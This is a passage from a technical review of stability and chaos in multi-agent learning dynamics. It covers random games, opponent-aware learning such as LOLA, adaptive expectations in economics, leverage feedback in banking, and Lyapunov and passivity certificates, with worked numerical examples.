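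In the zero-sum game, any forgetting (α > 0) makes the equilibrium stable, because small deviations then shrink at rate α. If the game is not zero-sum, the equilibrium becomes unstable under linearization once |ε_X + ε_Y|, the size of the summed tie rewards, exceeds roughly 6α/β. Sato and Crutchfield use ε_X = 0.5 and α = 0.01. With these values and β = 1, the equilibrium is stable only if ε_Y is within about 0.06 of −0.5.

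They find a chaotic attractor at ε_Y = −0.365 and a simple cycle at ε_Y = 0.025. For β = 1, small deviations from the equilibrium grow more than six times as fast in the case with the simple cycle, so the size of an unstable eigenvalue is a poor guide to how complicated the resulting behaviour will be.

### Random games with many moves

Results from one small game might not generalize, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player, and let the players learn by almost the same rule. The joint state has 98 dimensions. A parameter Γ sets how the two players' payoffs are related. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are independent.

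Players with short memories in nearly zero-sum games usually converged. When memories were longer and payoffs less opposed, play became cyclic or chaotic. In the most extreme example, the probability of a move fell as low as 10⁻⁷² before players suddenly began using it again. Payoffs also alternated between calm and turbulent periods, much as prices do in financial markets.

Galla and Farmer estimated the stability boundary by linearizing around a fixed point and averaging over all games with a given Γ, in the limit of infinitely many moves. For a given Γ, the estimated boundary depends only on the ratio α/β, and it matched the simulations well. As with May's criterion, a linear calculation using only statistics was enough to locate where stability ends in typical cases.

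They conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable. They argue that in high-dimensional chaos, no player could collect enough data to forecast the opponent, whatever learning algorithm the player used. However, their simulations cover only one family of learning rules, and in the game xy, a small change to the rule can have a large effect.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to p players who all affect one another. For independent payoffs, and with β rescaled to allow for the number of moves, the players have a stable fixed point only if

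α/β > √(e(p − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718.

The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. In two-player zero-sum games, any forgetting is enough for stability, but with three or more players a range of memory lengths produces chaos. Sanders and colleagues conclude that complex behaviour is the norm in complicated games with many players. The exception is games with positively correlated payoffs, where players with long memories tend to reach one of many stable fixed points.

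The evidence for large groups is mostly theoretical. A game with ten players and ten moves each has a hundred billion payoffs, so the simulations stopped at five players with four moves each. At that size the formula predicts more instability than the simulations show. The runs counted as chaotic also include any that had not settled after 500,000 steps, although some runs that look chaotic eventually settle at a fixed point.

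Forgetting can make learning stable, but it also pulls every player towards choosing all moves equally often. With a high enough α/β, the players settle close to random play, which may be far from an equilibrium of the original game.

### Neighbours matter more than numbers

In Sanders and colleagues' model, adding a player also adds an opponent for everyone else. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) separates the two effects by placing Q-learning agents on a network where each plays only against its neighbours. An exploration rate T replaces α/β. The stability condition contains the number of neighbours per agent, N₀, but not the total number of agents.

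For independent payoffs, the condition reduces to T > √(eN₀), which is Sanders and colleagues' formula with the number of neighbours, N₀, in place of the number of opponents. In a ring, every agent has two neighbours, so the threshold is the same for ten agents as for ten thousand. In a fully connected network, going from ten agents to a thousand raises the threshold more than tenfold.

Their experiments are consistent with this. When 50 agents played a network version of rock-paper-scissors, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough for convergence in a ring, while a fully connected network needed a much higher rate. In randomly drawn games, adding agents to a ring did not change the exploration rate at which every game converged.

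The theory describes typical games, not every game. It assumes that all agents have very many actions and the same number of neighbours, so it does not cover a marketplace with a few hubs that connect to everyone.

Czechowski and Piliouras (2022) prove in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* that a broad class of continuous-time learning rules can't produce a chaotic attractor if each player has two actions and at most one other player affects its payoffs. This holds for any payoffs and any number of players, though the players may still cycle forever. If the network of who affects whom is connected, it contains at most one feedback loop, and the players outside the loop only react to it. These conditions can't be relaxed much, because chaos can occur with two players who have three actions each, and with three players who have two actions each but affect one another freely.

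### Adding learners at a fixed step size

When agents learn in discrete rounds, crowding can cause chaos even if they all want accurate predictions. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022), Piliouras and Yu study agents whose predictions change the outcome they are all trying to predict, like hedge funds whose trades move the price they forecast. Agent i has influence λ_i, and the influences sum to L. The more weight the agents put on a feature of the data, the less that feature predicts the outcome.

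In their simulated example there are two features, and the stable prediction puts a weight of 0.7 on the first. Linearization shows that a deviation shared by all agents is multiplied each round by

1 − 4.2η(1 + L).

The agents overshoot when this factor is negative, and the fixed point becomes unstable when the factor falls below −1. If η = 0.05 and each agent has an influence of one, the factor is −0.89 with eight agents and −1.1 with nine. Halving the step size raises the largest stable number of agents from eight to 18.

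Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed step size shared by all agents, chaos appears once L is large enough. They also prove that for any fixed set of influences, the agents converge if their step sizes are small enough, under mild conditions on the equilibrium. A designer who knows L in advance can therefore choose a safe step size, but no fixed step size stays safe if influential agents keep joining.

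The instability comes from the agents' total influence, L, rather than their number. If each of n agents has an influence of 1/n, L stays at one and adding agents doesn't change the factor above. A single agent with enough influence can also become chaotic on its own.

The proof covers the case where all agents start with the same model, so one number describes the whole collective. For large L, this number can cycle through three values. By Li and Yorke's 1975 theorem, the system then has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting states whose trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close and move apart again. This proves that chaotic trajectories exist, but not that a typical starting state leads to one. In the simulation with L = 14 and η = 0.05, predictions fluctuated erratically over the 100 rounds shown.

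### Adaptive and unequal learning rates

One possible remedy is to let agents adjust their learning rates. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) test this in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, using a large population of drivers who choose between two routes that get slower as traffic increases. At equilibrium, a share b of the drivers takes the first route. With a fixed learning rate a, scaled to include population size, this equilibrium is stable if ab(1 − b) is below 2.

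The adaptive drivers learn faster when the two routes have performed similarly in the past and more slowly when one has clearly been better. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove that chaos persists if the routes have different costs and the lowest permitted learning rate is high enough. From almost every starting point, the average difference between the routes tends to zero even while traffic keeps fluctuating, so the drivers' learning rate settles at the constant value they use when the routes look equally good.

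They also warn that the chaotic set need not attract nearby states and may coexist with a stable cycle. In one of their examples, adaptive drivers end up in chaos, while drivers with the corresponding fixed rate settle into a regular cycle from the same starting state. The theorem does not cover learning rates that shrink to zero. Such rates would eventually pass the local test in this game, but in the game xy, simultaneous gradient players never get closer to equilibrium, even with a shrinking step size.

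Differences between the agents don't prevent chaos either. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) let drivers have different learning rates and starting beliefs. They prove that the population converges if all drivers learn slowly enough, and is chaotic if all learn fast enough and the routes have different costs.

In the main example, half the drivers learn three times as fast as the rest, b is 0.3, and a factor σ multiplies everyone's learning rate. There are infinitely many equilibria, but each starting state can lead to only one of them. The equilibrium for the example's starting state has 17% of the slow learners and 43% of the fast learners on the first route. Linearization shows that this equilibrium loses stability when σ exceeds about 4.6.

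Bielawski and colleagues prove that even when the system is unstable, the share of drivers on the first route, averaged over time, always converges to b, and both routes have the same average delay. Someone who saw only these long-run averages would conclude that the system had settled. Yet the drivers are worse off than at equilibrium, because the total delay on a route rises faster than in proportion to its traffic. With linear delays, the extra delay as a fraction of the equilibrium delay is V/(b(1 − b)), where V is the variance of the first route's share. If b is 0.3 and the share has a standard deviation of 0.2, drivers lose 19% more time than at equilibrium.

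### What no learning rule can guarantee

Much depends on the learning rule, but two theorems, each under specific conditions, limit the prospects of finding one that converges in every game.

A learning rule is uncoupled if players adjust using their own payoffs and everyone's current behaviour, but not the other players' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic, memoryless uncoupled rule in continuous time can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium, a joint strategy from which no player gains by deviating alone. This holds even when the rule only has to work for games with a single equilibrium.

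Their argument uses the Jacobian of the learning dynamics in a game with three players and two actions each, where everyone randomizes at the only equilibrium. When two players follow their equilibrium strategies, the third is indifferent between her actions. If she deviates slightly, the new joint state is the equilibrium of another game, in which her payoffs are the same but the others' differ. She can't tell the two games apart, so a rule that rests at every equilibrium must leave her where she is. A player's own deviation therefore doesn't make her correct her strategy, and all the diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so they can't all have negative real parts. The theorem excludes the borderline case in which a real part is zero.

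Players may still reach equilibrium if they use information about one another's payoffs, play games from an easier class (such as Rosen's monotone games), or use randomness. Milionis and colleagues point to later work by Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in which an uncoupled rule with random choices almost always reaches an approximate equilibrium.

Milionis and colleagues proved the second theorem, which holds even if players know everything about the game. It covers any deterministic rule that maps the current joint strategy continuously to the next, in discrete or continuous time. They use a two-player game with three actions per player, whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. If the loop attracted every state uniformly, the space of all joint strategies, which has no hole, would have to shrink continuously onto the loop, which has one. That is impossible, so some trajectories must stay away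 from the loop or leave it again.

The game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Milionis and colleagues also prove a version for approximate equilibria that still holds when the payoffs change slightly. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this version covers strategies from which a player could gain up to about 0.09 by deviating. It treats the whole set of approximate equilibria as the long-run destination, so it does not rule out a learning rule that leads to one exact equilibrium.

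Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out such a rule, in which players simply pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it from wherever they are. This converges in every game, including the degenerate one. The theorem of Milionis and colleagues doesn't rule this out because it covers only rules that treat all connected equilibria alike.

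It is hard to compute which way to move. Biggar and colleagues show that an equilibrium on a given line can be found quickly, so anyone who could efficiently compute the direction of a single step could also efficiently find an equilibrium. Computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do that. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges to equilibrium is hard to compute in the same way, even if it takes exponentially many steps. Under a standard assumption from complexity theory, they prove a partial version: players cannot efficiently compute both such a rule and a Lyapunov function for it. The general conjecture remains open.

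These results rule out certain universal guarantees, but none of them implies that a particular collective is unstable. An analyst has to examine the collective's actual game and learning rule to determine whether it is stable.

### The edge of stability

The linear test can also be too pessimistic. For a neural network trained by gradient descent, the earlier step-size condition becomes η < 2/a along a direction with curvature a and no rotation. By this test, training should be unstable whenever the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the training loss, exceeds 2/η, or 200 for a step size of 0.01.

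In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen and colleagues reported that networks routinely reach this threshold. With each step computed from the full training set, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered just above it. The loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over longer ones.

A loss with two parameters, yx²/2, shows how this can happen. The curvature in x is y, so with η = 0.1 the threshold is y = 20. Suppose training starts at y = 21 and x = 0.1. Each step multiplies x by about −1.1, so x oscillates with growing size, as the linear test predicts. But each step also lowers y by 0.05x². After about 35 steps, x has reached a size of 1.5 and y has fallen below 20. The oscillation then dies out, and training ends at x = 0 and y ≈ 18.9, where the loss is zero.

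The linear test correctly predicted that the state would leave its starting region, but training still succeeded because the instability pushed the state towards a flatter region. Damian, Nichani and Lee described this mechanism for neural networks in 2022 and called it self-stabilization. It depends on the third derivatives of the loss, which a Jacobian at one point does not include.

A collective can't always escape in the same way. The drivers in Bielawski and colleagues' study also have a shared function to minimise, and their equilibria differ in how stable they are. But from any given starting state the drivers can reach only one equilibrium, so the oscillations can't move them to a more stable one, and the extra congestion persists.

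## What changes when agents anticipate one another or the guarantee?

The learners described so far react to what has happened. People, firms and some AI systems also act on what they expect others to do and on how stable they believe the collective is. When those expectations change, the couplings can change too.

### Couplings that depend on the policy

Economists faced this problem in the 1970s, when governments used models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote such a model as y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)), where y is the state of the economy, x the policy variables, θ a list of behavioural parameters and ε random shocks. Economists usually estimated θ once and then simulated different policies. Lucas objected that θ comes from people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, an argument now called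 the Lucas critique. He replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule.

In one of Lucas's examples, suppliers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price rises unexpectedly, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices have gone up. If relative prices have variance τ² and the general level has variance σ² around its expected value, their best guess is that a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the surprise is a change in their relative price, and they raise output in proportion. Data from a period of steady policy show a stable link between inflation and output. But if the government raises inflation permanently, suppliers come to expect it and output returns to its trend.

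Under the same formula, reducing errors can push a spectral radius from below one to above one. Suppose two firms each carry half of their own deviation into the next period and also react to the other's price. That price moves partly because of real news, with variance 1, and partly because of errors, with variance σ², so each firm sets its coupling at 0.8/(1 + σ²). When σ² is 1, the coupling is 0.4 and the spectral radius is 0.9. A regulator who wants a calmer market makes the firms check their prices, which cuts σ² to 0.25. If the matrix stayed the same, disturbances would be smaller and would die out as fast as before. But the firms now trust each other's prices more, so the coupling rises to 0.64 and the spectral radius to 1.14.

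Lucas thought that fitted models can still forecast well over short periods because people usually adapt slowly, although they respond immediately to some changes, such as a tax that everyone knows is temporary. He also thought that economists could estimate θ(λ) if the government followed a rule that people understood. Similarly, an analyst may be able to estimate how a collective's spectral radius depends on an operator's announced rules, but a one-off, unexplained change would not provide the data to do so.

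### A linear test for agents who learn to forecast

Economists have their own linear test for agents who forecast an outcome that depends on their forecasts. The standard example is the cobweb market, where farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price. If they expect a price of pᵉ, the actual price is

p = μ + αpᵉ,

plus random noise. The slope α is negative because a high expected price leads to a large harvest, which lowers the actual price. In equilibrium the forecast is correct, so the price is μ/(1 − α).

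If farmers expect last year's price to recur, each year's deviation from the equilibrium price is α times the previous one, and the market is stable only if |α| is below one. With μ = 60 and α = −4, the equilibrium price is 12 and deviations grow fourfold each year. Suppose instead that farmers forecast the average of all past prices. If their first forecast is 12.5, their next forecasts are 10, 15, 10, 12.5 and 12. The error grows at first, but each new price has less weight in the average than the one before did when it was added, so the farmers overreact less and less.

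Evans and Honkapohja developed a general test for such learners, called E-stability, which Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, explain. Suppose all agents forecast with a model whose parameters are φ. Their forecasts affect the economy, which then behaves according to parameters T(φ). At a fixed point of T, the agents' model is correct. The fixed point is E-stable if it is stable under

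dφ/dτ = T(φ) − φ,

which is the case when every eigenvalue of T's Jacobian there has a real part below one. In the cobweb market, the condition is α < 1. Bray and Savin, and later Marcet and Sargent, proved that agents who estimate their model by least squares converge with probability one if α is below one, and with probability zero if it is above one.

The test has the form of a continuous-time condition because each update is smaller than the last. If farmers instead give the newest price a fixed weight g, the growth factor is 1 − g(1 − α), and stability requires g < 2/(1 − α), or 0.4 when α = −4. Evans and McGough report typical weights of 0.01 to 0.05 for quarterly data. But agents who keep a fixed weight never quite settle, because each new random shock moves their estimates.

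Laboratory markets partly support the E-stability test. In *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, Bao and Duffy (2016) paid groups of three people to forecast prices in cobweb markets for 50 rounds and told them the price equation. When α was −2, the test that assumes farmers expect the last price to recur predicted instability, but all 11 groups converged, as E-stability predicted. When α was −4, E-stability still predicted convergence, but six of the ten groups did not settle near the equilibrium.

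Bao and Duffy attribute the difference to how people reason about one another. With μ = 60 and a negative α, the price can't exceed 60, so no sensible person forecasts more. If everyone knows that, nobody should forecast less than 60 + 60α, which in turn lowers the highest sensible forecast. An equilibrium is eductively stable if this reasoning eventually rules out every other forecast. In a large market this requires |α| to be below one, but a version of the condition for three forecasters allows any α between −3 and 1. The groups' results fit this version, although two values on either side of −3 can't establish the exact boundary. All 14 people who forecast alone at α = −4 converged, which suggests that the difficulty was predicting the others.

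Bao, Dai and Duffy (2024), in *Least Squares Learning?*, tested the learning process more directly by asking people to choose the parameters of their own forecasting model. By their weaker criterion, 97.8% of the forecasts converged, yet only about a fifth of the participants adjusted their parameters as least-squares learners would. E-stability can therefore predict the outcome even when its account of learning is wrong. But the experiment used α = −0.5, which passes all three tests, so the result does not favour any one test over the others.

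Passing the tests does not ensure convergence within a useful time either. *From Self-Fulfilling Mistakes to Behavioral Learning Equilibria* (Hommes, 2017) describes markets with six forecasters, an equilibrium price of 60 and a slope of either −0.95 or +0.95, both of which pass. With the negative slope, the price settled at 60 within about ten rounds. With the positive slope, the forecasters quickly agreed on a wrong price, which kept oscillating around 60. In that market, an average forecast of 81 produces a price of 80, so a forecast 21 units from equilibrium looks almost correct. With the negative slope, the same forecast produces a price of 40, and the forecasters learn at once that they were wrong.

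### Beliefs about stability

Trend-following could explain those oscillations. If forecasters in the positive market add the latest price change to the last price, the eigenvalues become complex with magnitude 0.976, and the swings halve about every 28 rounds. If they add more than 1.05 times the latest change, the equilibrium becomes unstable.

*Expectations Formation and Stability of Large Socioeconomic Systems* (Grandmont, 1998) relates this kind of instability to agents' beliefs. Agents who are unsure whether the system is stable are willing to extrapolate many kinds of trend, including divergent ones, from small deviations, and this makes the learning dynamics locally unstable. If agents are fairly sure of stability and extrapolate only convergent trends, the system may be stable. Grandmont calls this an "uncertainty principle" and finds it for several kinds of learning, including least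 squares and Bayesian learning.

Suppose an asset's price deviation today is 0.8 times the deviation that traders expect tomorrow. If they expected yesterday's deviation to persist, it would shrink by 20% a day. Instead, they calculate the ratio r between the last two deviations and use it to project two days ahead, from yesterday to tomorrow. The next ratio is then 0.8r². If r is 1.2, the ratios fall to 1.15, 1.06 and 0.90, and the deviation dies out. If r is 1.3, they rise to 1.35, 1.46 and 1.71, and the deviation explodes. Only the ratio matters, so even tiny disturbances can start an explosion. But if traders never project a ratio above one, every deviation shrinks by at least 20% a day.

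In this market, traders' belief in a stability guarantee could make the guarantee true. An analyst could not show this with the usual Jacobian, because the ratio of two deviations is undefined at the equilibrium and the forecasting rule has no derivative there.

### Agents that shape one another's learning

An agent can also anticipate how another agent will learn. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), or LOLA, each agent assumes that its opponent is about to take one ordinary gradient step, and chooses its own update to maximise its payoff after that step. Suppose agent 1 controls x and has payoff V₁, while agent 2 controls y and has payoff V₂. Agent 1 expects y to change by Δy = a ∂V₂/∂y, where a is the look-ahead rate. To first order, it then moves x in the direction

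∂V₁/∂x + (∂²V₁/∂x∂y) Δy + (∂Δy/∂x)(∂V₁/∂y).

The first term is ordinary gradient play. The second adjusts for the opponent's expected update, and the third is meant to influence that update. The original algorithm drops the second term.

In the zero-sum game xy from the previous section, the two extra terms add damping to the Jacobian's diagonal. With a look-ahead rate and step size of 0.1, the eigenvalues change from 1 ± 0.1i to 0.98 ± 0.1i, so deviations shrink by 1.5% per step instead of growing by 0.5%. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because the players use each other's payoffs.

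LOLA can also improve the outcome. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents learn to play tit-for-tat in this game, copying the other player's previous move.

The third term can push the agents away from a stable equilibrium, a flaw that *COLA* (2022) traces to the factor ∂V₁/∂y. At an equilibrium, each agent's payoff is flat in its own action, so the first two terms vanish. But the payoff usually still depends on the other agent's action, so the third term may not vanish. Each agent also assumes a naive opponent, which is false when both use LOLA.

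Suppose two firms with no costs choose outputs x and y and sell at a price of 3 − x − y. Under ordinary gradient play, both settle at an output of 1 and earn a profit of 1. If they use LOLA with a = 0.5, each firm expects its own expansion to make the other cut output. Both expand to 1.5, the price falls to zero and neither earns a profit. The new fixed point is stable, and deviations from it die out at least as fast as the slowest ones did before, so the linear test would not reveal the lost profit.

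Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call this behaviour "arrogant" and show that dropping the third term repairs it. Agents then still anticipate one another but no longer try to shape one another. Letcher and colleagues prove that this method, LookAhead, converges locally to equilibria in all differentiable games and avoids strict saddles. Their own method, stable opponent shaping, keeps part of the third term but reduces it near a fixed point, so the same guarantees hold. The two firms would then return to an output of 1.

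These guarantees are local, so they don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, use a similar correction to make a preferred equilibrium easier to reach. They certify a ball around the equilibrium with radius

(m + λc)/(2K).

Here m is the strength of the pull from ordinary learning, λ is the weight on the correction, c is the pull that the correction adds, and K bounds how fast the Jacobian changes with the agents' parameters. If c is positive, the correction enlarges the ball. It also moves the fixed point by an amount proportional to λ, so agents should phase out the correction once they are inside the original equilibrium's region of attraction.

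The proof compares the two radii using the same K. If m = 1, c = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and K = 1, the correction raises the radius from 0.5 to 0.55. But if the correction also raises K to 1.2, the radius falls to 0.46. A positive c therefore does not always enlarge the certified region.

The experiments give more direct evidence about the true basin. In a Stag Hunt, the share of starting states that led to cooperation rose from 27.0% to 42.6%, and every state on the grid that had reliably led to cooperation continued to do so. Shcherbinin and colleagues did not measure c but found that the correction mostly pointed towards cooperation. Their tests with neural networks were inconclusive. In the cooking game Overcooked, the median return was zero for every method, and one unusually successful run accounted for the correction's higher average.

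### Learning rules with memory

Agents that remember enough of the past can anticipate one another without knowing the others' payoffs. Optimistic gradient play does this by remembering one gradient. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium – Except When They Do* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) studies a broad class of such rules, called higher-order because each agent has internal variables besides its strategy.

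For any game with an isolated equilibrium in which players randomize over all their actions, some higher-order learning rule makes that equilibrium locally stable. The same rule also works for games with slightly different payoffs, so a designer who knows the game reasonably well can choose a rule that works. But no such rule works for every game, because for any given rule there is a game with a single equilibrium of this kind that the rule fails to reach.

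Toonsi and Shamma show that in coordination games, where players want to match each other, stabilizing the randomized equilibrium can require a learning rule that is unstable by itself. An agent using such a rule could diverge if its opponent stopped responding as expected.

### Using up the safety margin

Agents who believe a system is stable can also make it less stable. In *Endogenous Risk* (2003), Danielsson and Shin argue that financial risk comes partly from traders' reactions to one another, while standard risk models treat it as outside traders' control. Many banks limit their borrowing according to recent volatility, so a calm period lets them take on more leverage (the ratio of assets to their own capital).

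Suppose banks keep leverage at L. If asset prices fall by 1%, each bank loses L% of its capital and must sell about (L − 1)% of its assets to restore its leverage. If selling 1% of the assets lowers prices by 0.05%, the initial fall causes a further fall of 0.05(L − 1)%. The growth factor per round of selling is therefore 0.05(L − 1), which reaches one at a leverage of 21.

Now let banks set L at 20% divided by daily volatility. If all the rounds of selling happen within a day, they multiply the outside shocks by 1/(1 − growth factor). Solving the two conditions together gives:

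| Size of outside shocks | Leverage | Growth factor | Daily volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5 | 0.48 | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 14 | 0.65 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 19.1 | 0.90 | 1.05% |

Cutting the outside shocks to a tenth of their size reduces volatility by less than half, because banks use most of the added safety to borrow more. As the shocks approach zero, leverage approaches 21 and volatility approaches 0.95%. An analyst who measured the growth factor at 0.48 and then helped calm the market would have moved the market close to the stability boundary.

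Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014) derive a similar effect in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* and call it the volatility paradox. In their model, risk created within the financial system persists in crises even when outside risk is very low. Better tools for sharing risk can lead to higher leverage and more frequent crises.

In the simple model the banks never cross the boundary, because measured volatility rises as they approach it. They can cross it if their measurements lag. For example, after a run of unusually small shocks, measured volatility might be 0.8%, which permits a leverage of 25 and so produces a growth factor of 1.2.

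### When incentives add damping

Despite these cases, strategic agents need not invalidate every linear stability result, because their responses often weaken the destabilising couplings. In the cobweb market, a farmer who foresees a low price earns more by planting less, which raises the price.

Suppose a share s of farmers forecast the price correctly, while the rest expect last year's price. The growth factor changes from α to

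α(1 − s)/(1 − αs).

For α = −4, the market becomes stable once more than 37.5% of farmers have foresight. If half of them have it, the market is stable however strong the negative feedback. If α is above one, each forecast pushes the price further in its own direction, and foresight makes the market more unstable. With α = 1.2, the growth factor rises to 1.5 when half the farmers have foresight.

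Even incentives that help stabilize a market can weaken once it is stable. Brock and Hommes showed in 1997 that if accurate forecasting is costly, agents abandon it when prices are calm, because a simple forecast then works almost as well. Once enough agents switch, the market becomes unstable again and accurate forecasting is again worth paying for. This cycle can repeat endlessly, sometimes chaotically.

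A regulator can also limit a coupling directly, so its size no longer depends on what agents expect. With the numbers above, a leverage limit of 15 keeps the growth factor at or below 0.7, however calm the market seems. The limit fails if banks can borrow outside it, or if so many buyers withdraw that selling 1% of the assets lowers prices by more than about 0.07%.

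## Can Lyapunov methods supply the guarantee that linearization lacks?

Unlike the linear test, Lyapunov's direct method can often show how large a disturbance a collective can recover from. The analyst looks for a Lyapunov function V that is zero at the fixed point, is positive at every other state nearby, and decreases along every trajectory. This doesn't require linearizing the agents' rules or solving the equations, because the rate of change of V can be computed from its derivatives and the rules themselves.

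### How far the guarantee reaches

Take the cubic example, dx/dt = −x + ax³, and let V = x²/2. Then

dV/dt = x(−x + ax³) = −x²(1 − ax²),

which is negative for every nonzero x closer to zero than 1/√a. All of these states return to zero, so this simple function recovers the whole basin.

With two or more variables, a trajectory can leave the region where V falls, and V may then rise. The certified region must therefore be a level set, meaning all states where V is at most some number c. If the level set is bounded and V falls everywhere in it except at the fixed point, a trajectory that starts inside can't leave, because V would have to rise above c.

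Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, demonstrate the difference with the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same event. At the opera, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2, and at the football these payoffs are reversed. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose the opera. Under continuous gradient play, p changes at the rate (5q − 2)/2 and q at the rate (5p − 3)/2, as long as both stay between 0 and 1. The players end up at the opera if p + q starts above 1, and at the football if it starts below 1.

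Let V be the squared distance from the opera outcome, 2(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)². If the players start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, V falls from 1.83 to about 1.48, then rises to 4 as they settle on football. The starting state is therefore in the region where V falls but outside the opera outcome's basin of attraction. The level set that Bichler and colleagues certify, V ≤ 0.8, lies inside the basin and covers about 31% of starting states, while the basin covers half.

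A successful linear test supplies a candidate for V. If A is a stable Jacobian in continuous time, the equation AᵀP + PA = −I has a positive definite solution P, and xᵀPx falls along every trajectory of the linear system. The analyst can then work out how far from the equilibrium xᵀPx still falls under the agents' full rules. In the cubic example, this method gives V = x²/2.

Ordinary distance from the fixed point is not always a suitable Lyapunov function. In another game from Bichler and colleagues, dx/dt = −x − 4y and dy/dt = x − y/2. The players spiral in to zero, but their distance from it sometimes increases, for instance at x = 1 and y = −1. Bichler and colleagues use the Lyapunov function x² + 2y², which falls at the rate 2(x + y)². This rate is zero whenever y = −x, but the players can't stay on that line except at zero, so they still converge by La Salle's invariance principle.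 The cross terms cancel in the derivative of x² + 4y², so that function falls at the rate 2x² + 4y², which is positive everywhere except at zero.

### Functions for particular kinds of game

In a potential game, one function f captures every player's incentives: its derivative with respect to a player's action equals the derivative of that player's payoff. The two firms from the previous section, which sell at a price of 3 − x − y, have the potential

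f = 3x + 3y − x² − y² − xy.

Gradient play moves both firms uphill on f, which has a single peak of 3 at x = y = 1. We can therefore use V = 3 − f as a Lyapunov function to prove convergence from every starting point. If a potential has several peaks, the players may end up at any of them.

The proof depends on the learning rule as well as the game, so it gives no guarantee if the analyst has the wrong rule. For example, if the firms switch to LOLA at the peak, they move to outputs of 1.5 and f falls to 2.25, so V rises.

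For zero-sum games, the usual function is relative entropy, summed over both players. For a player with equilibrium strategy x* and current strategy x, it equals Σ x*ᵢ ln(x*ᵢ/xᵢ). Sato and Crutchfield's learners conserve this energy-like sum when they never forget. If player 1 starts rock-paper-scissors with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and player 2 starts at equilibrium, the sum stays at 0.057, which keeps every probability between 19% and 50%. Because the function is constant, it proves that the players stay near the equilibrium, but not that they approach it.

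Discrete steps can remove even that guarantee, as they do in the game xy. When Bichler and colleagues simulated gradient steps in matching pennies, a zero-sum game with two actions per player, the players also spiralled away from the equilibrium.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, identified a further class, now usually called contractive games. In these large-population games, when agents change their actions, the payoffs of the actions they abandon improve by at least as much as those of the actions they adopt. Traffic often works this way, since drivers who move to a faster road slow it down. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that the equilibria of these games are globally stable under a wide range of learning rules. But the proof also needs a technical condition on how agents decide to switch, so rules that converge in every potential game may not converge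 in contractive games.

According to *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018), the original approach needed a separate Lyapunov function for each learning rule, but Zusai later found a single formula for a wide range of economically reasonable rules.

### Certifying the rule and the game separately

A learning rule turns payoffs into behaviour, which the game turns back into payoffs, so the two form a feedback loop. Passivity, a concept from control engineering, lets an analyst check the rule and the game separately. A system with input u and output y is passive if it has a storage function S that never rises faster than the dot product u·y. If S is interpreted as stored energy, a passive system can't give out more energy than it has stored and received. *Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model* (Park, Martins and Shamma, 2019) is a tutorial on using this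 idea for large populations.

Suppose agents keep a score for each action, add its payoff to the score over time, and choose actions in proportion to the exponential of their scores. This rule is known as replicator dynamics. Let x be the population's current mix of actions, p the payoffs, and x* an equilibrium that uses every action, where the payoffs are p*. If S is the relative entropy between x* and x, a short calculation gives

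dS/dt = (x − x*)·(p − p*).

This equation comes from the learning rule and holds in any game with such an equilibrium. If F(x) lists the payoffs when the population's mix is x, a contractive game satisfies

(x − y)·(F(x) − F(y)) ≤ 0

for any two mixes x and y, whatever the learning rule. Setting y = x* and combining the two statements shows that S never rises. If the inequality is strict whenever the two mixes differ, S falls to zero from any start that uses every action.

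*Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) gives an example with three routes through a road network. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares of drivers on each route, the travel times are 3x₁ + x₃, 2x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃. The travel times are equal at the equilibrium, where the shares are 4/11, 6/11 and 1/11. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the deviations from these shares, S falls at the rate 3d₁² + 2d₂² + d₃² under replicator dynamics, so the drivers converge to the equilibrium from any start that uses all three routes.

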